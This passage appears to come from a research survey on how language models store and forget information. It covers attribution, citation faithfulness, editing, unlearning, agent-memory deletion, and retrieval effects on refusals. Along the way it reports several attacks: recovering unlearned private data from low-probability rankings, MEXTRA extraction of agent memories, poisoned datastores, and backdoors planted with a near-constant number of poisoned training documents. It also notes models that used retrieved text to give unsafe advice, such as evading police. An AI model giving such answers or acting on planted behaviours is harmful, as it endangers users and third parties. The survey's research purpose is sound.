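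Neural networks usually violate the formula's assumptions, and for a language model $H$ is too large to invert, so engineers approximate it. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations on small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed sentences that could teach a particular fact, such as those mentioning both Paris and France, and trained a second model on the rest. If only the first model learned the fact, the removed sentences should have taught it. They checked how many of the ten sentences that each approximation ranked as most influential mentioned both names.

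For facts, the best approximation got at most 35 per cent right with one collection of text and 26 per cent with Wikipedia. Most of the other highly ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names. Results for grammar ranged from 86 per cent for sentences like "There are few cars" to 30 per cent for sentences like "The boy hurt himself", which a simple keyword search found every time.

Sometimes a model's knowledge of a fact does not depend on any small set of sentences. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts that its training text supported well. After the researchers removed the relevant sentences and retrained, the new model failed on only 261 of them. It may have guessed the others from related text. Even complete retraining without the obvious sources may therefore fail to remove a fact.

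### Whether the cited passage caused the answer

When a system copies the nearest case's answer, that case is the source of the answer. A language model may instead give an answer it learned in training, and it may ignore or misread the passages in its prompt. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) therefore distinguishes a correct citation, whose passage supports the statement, from a faithful one, whose passage also helped cause the model to make the statement.

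Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily a model can be made to cite the wrong passage. They gave Qwen2.5-7B five passages and had it cite one for each sentence of its answer. They then copied four words from one sentence of the answer into a passage the model had not cited for it, and asked the question again. For example, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

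The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 per cent on a set based on web pages. Other researchers had trained three versions of the model to search for and give correct answers, and these did no better overall. The experiment could have detected a change of about seven percentage points. Rewarding correct answers evidently doesn't teach a model to cite the passage it used.

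Khan and Bhuyan describe the moved citations as unfaithful. The original citations may still have been faithful, since the test shows only that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a passage. An operator can check an answer by removing the cited passage and asking again. If the answer changes, the passage affected it. If it doesn't, the model may have relied on another passage or on its weights. This check takes seconds, whereas doing the same for a training example would require retraining the model.

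### Editing weights and unlearning

Model editing corrects a single fact by changing a few of a model's weights or adding some. Earlier tests reported success rates of about 96 per cent. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied six editing methods to questions that Llama-2-7B had got wrong, and found that the edited models answered only 38.5 per cent of them correctly.

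The earlier tests had made the task much easier. They supplied the correct previous words as the model wrote its answer, so one mistake could not lead to another, and they cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hid any false statements that followed. Under realistic conditions, success fell to about 10 per cent after 1,000 successive edits. The models had seven or eight billion parameters and are now old, and newer editing methods may do better.

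Unlearning aims to produce the model that would have resulted from training without certain examples. Some methods only change the prompt or filter the output, so the information remains in the model's weights. Others train the model to do badly on the unwanted examples while trying to preserve its other abilities.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested five methods of the second kind. They taught a model the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people, then made it unlearn some of them. After one of the methods, the model usually produced nonsense when asked for an unlearned postcode. But the researchers recovered up to 97 per cent of these postcodes by choosing the letters and digits to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

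This works because training against an answer can push it to the bottom of the model's ranking without erasing it. Suppose the next character of a postcode is 7. In a model that was never trained on the postcode, 7 could rank anywhere among the ten digits. If the unlearned model always ranks the correct digit last, anyone who can see the ranking can read off the postcode. The attack requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which are available to anyone who can download the weights.

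Other tests found that information survives unlearning. A review, *SoK* (2025), concludes that current methods tend to hide knowledge, which can return after fine-tuning on harmless data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites studies that recovered information by rephrasing questions or translating them into other languages. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six methods on three models and found that the methods tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model's general abilities. When Merullo and colleagues edited a model's weights to remove recitation, the model also lost many rare facts.

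### Deleting a record and its copies

Deletion works much better if the weights never held the information. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) examined a model trained to look facts up in a database instead of memorising them. In each of 12,228 tests, they deleted a fact and any entries that stated it under other names, then asked the model about it. With the database search switched off, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11 per cent of the time.

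With the search switched on, the model could sometimes work out the answer from similar entries. If someone deletes the entry naming the capital of the United States, another may still say that the seat of its government is Washington. On the model's original database, accuracy fell from about 46 per cent before deletion to 1 per cent afterwards. On databases with many such paraphrases added, it fell only from about 33 to 14 per cent.

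Most language models memorise facts, so deleting a document from their datastore does not remove any of its facts that they learned in training. In systems that summarise their records, deleting a record also leaves any lesson drawn from it. If the clinic's system had written the lesson "refer children under ten" from the record of a seven-year-old, that lesson would remain.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) told an agent an invented secret, copied its records into a summary, and deleted the original message. A single question then recovered the secret from Qwen2.5-7B in about two-thirds of cases. Agents that had never received the secret never produced it. In a separate test, the secret survived only as parts in different records, and the model had the information needed to combine them. Three models reconstructed the secret in 62 to 99 per cent of cases.

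Recovery of the deleted message fell to zero when the researchers also deleted or rebuilt every summary that had drawn on it. They had a complete record of those summaries, which real systems often lack. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) notes that language-model services let users delete messages but do not remove everything derived from them. Deleting the stored record partway through a task may have no effect. In the experiments of *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), the information survived in the agent's earlier answer, summary, plan and cache.

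Saleh and colleagues built their summary by copying, so their results don't show how often an ordinary summary would keep a secret. In *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a small language model wrote the memories and copied 14 of 35 planted secrets into them verbatim. After ordinary deletion, someone with access to all the stored files could recover all 35. The proposed remedy encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of its sources, so that destroying one source's key makes everything derived from that source unreadable.

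That remedy can destroy a lot of useful memory. A typical summary in the experiments drew on more than 100 messages. If a system forgets 1 per cent of messages at random, a summary of 100 messages has a chance of

$$1 - 0.99^{100} = 63\%$$

of including at least one of them. In the experiments, forgetting 1 per cent of messages erased 74.8 per cent of the derived memories.

### Keeping records private

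A datastore holds private records word for word, so if a search retrieves the wrong person's record, that record can appear in the answer. Saleh and colleagues cite an earlier attack, MEXTRA, that extracted private records from an agent's memory. Language models can also repeat private information from their training data, although usually only part of that data is recoverable.

A datastore lets its operator control access to each record. A hospital, for example, can limit each doctor's searches to the patients that doctor is treating. If it instead fine-tunes a model on every patient's records, all the doctors use the same weights, and the hospital can restrict access only by training the model to refuse certain questions or by filtering its answers. The datastore keeps this advantage only if the hospital applies the same restrictions to summaries, embeddings and backups of the records.

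### Agents that learn from their own mistakes

An agent that stores its own work can fill its case base with errors. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this with agents that answered questions about health records, planned a car's path and identified attacks on a network. Each began with 100 to 180 stored examples. These are the percentages of tasks they completed successfully under different rules for adding new ones:

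| New attempts stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The agents performed worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, and the difference was clear for two of them. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, whether or not the stored output was right. A mistake could therefore lead to a similar mistake on the next task, and the agent would store that one too.

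The researchers also deleted cases that had led to poor results. This raised the network agent's score from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent when they judged results against the correct answers, but the score fell from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent when a language model judged them. Deleting cases can therefore do harm if nobody can reliably tell good cases from bad ones. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, and current models may be less inclined to copy a bad example.

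Deleting a faulty rule may not remove it permanently. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an agent can write a faulty rule, follow it, and store a log of what it did. If an operator later deletes the rule but keeps the log, a model that reads the log may write the same rule again. They found an association between earlier and later rules that fits this explanation but doesn't prove that the earlier rules caused the later ones.

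One remedy is to generalise more lazily. The agent keeps only its logs and results. When a task arrives, it can write guidance for that task and discard it afterwards. On the simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout solved 54.7 per cent this way, compared with 26.7 per cent when it stored the guidance for later use. The stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next gained less, solving 96.0 per cent instead of 92.7. Discarding the guidance also helped both models on a shopping task. Errors in the logs can still affect later tasks, but the agent no longer retrieves old rules as if they were established facts.

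### Harmless documents and harmful answers

Retrieved text can also change whether a model refuses a dangerous request. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested this by putting 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Another language model judged whether each answer was safe.

Eight of the models behaved very differently with retrieval, mostly by giving more unsafe answers. The share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent. Unsafe documents were only a small part of the explanation, because about 95 per cent of the retrieved sets contained none. These are the percentages of unsafe answers from five of the models:

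| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Zephyr | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

Sometimes a model put harmless information to harmful use, as when it used a passage about police tracking cars by GPS to advise someone on evading the police. Sometimes it added dangerous details from its training, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training on ordinary questions doesn't carry over well to summarising documents. Their two settings also used different instructions, which may account for part of the change. Gemma's low figure is misleading because the model was poor at using documents and often refused harmless questions too.

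A later study found less evidence that harmless documents lead models to give harmful answers. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested five open-weight models on 346 harmful questions and selected the documents by hand, so search quality could not affect the results. All five models gave the most harmful answers when one document contained the answer. When the documents covered the same topic without giving the answer, three models gave harmful answers at roughly the same rate as without documents, or less often. Phi-4's rate was slightly higher than without documents, and Qwen2.5-7B's was clearly higher. Documents on unrelated topics made every model safer, so a longer prompt was not enough to raise the rate of harmful answers.

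The two studies used different questions and mostly different models, and automatic judges of harm agree only moderately with one another. Both studies found that a model's refusals without retrieval do not reliably predict its refusals with retrieval. Neither tested the current leading models.

### False records and poisoned training data

Anyone who can write to a system's case base can change its answers without access to the model. An agent that stores its conversations may let any user write to its memory.

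In the second study of refusals, Indira Saravanan and Fraser point out that their documents containing harmful answers could represent a poisoned store. The five models gave accurate answers to between 6 and 26 per cent of the harmful questions without documents, and to between 41 and 91 per cent with one such document in the prompt. These figures apply only when the search finds the document, which an attacker would also have to ensure. False records can affect ordinary decisions too, as Yao and colleagues found when they reversed the decisions in stored cases.

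Poisoning the training data takes longer to have an effect, because the attacker has to get documents into the data before training begins, but it may not take many documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of malicious documents needed to plant a hidden behaviour stayed nearly the same, so they made up a much smaller share of the largest training set than of the smallest.

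A false record in a case base mainly affects queries that retrieve it, and an operator who finds it can delete it along with anything derived from it. A behaviour planted during training is stored in the weights, which the model uses for every query. Deleting the malicious documents that caused it after training doesn't change those weights, so the operator has to retrain the model or rely on editing and unlearning.
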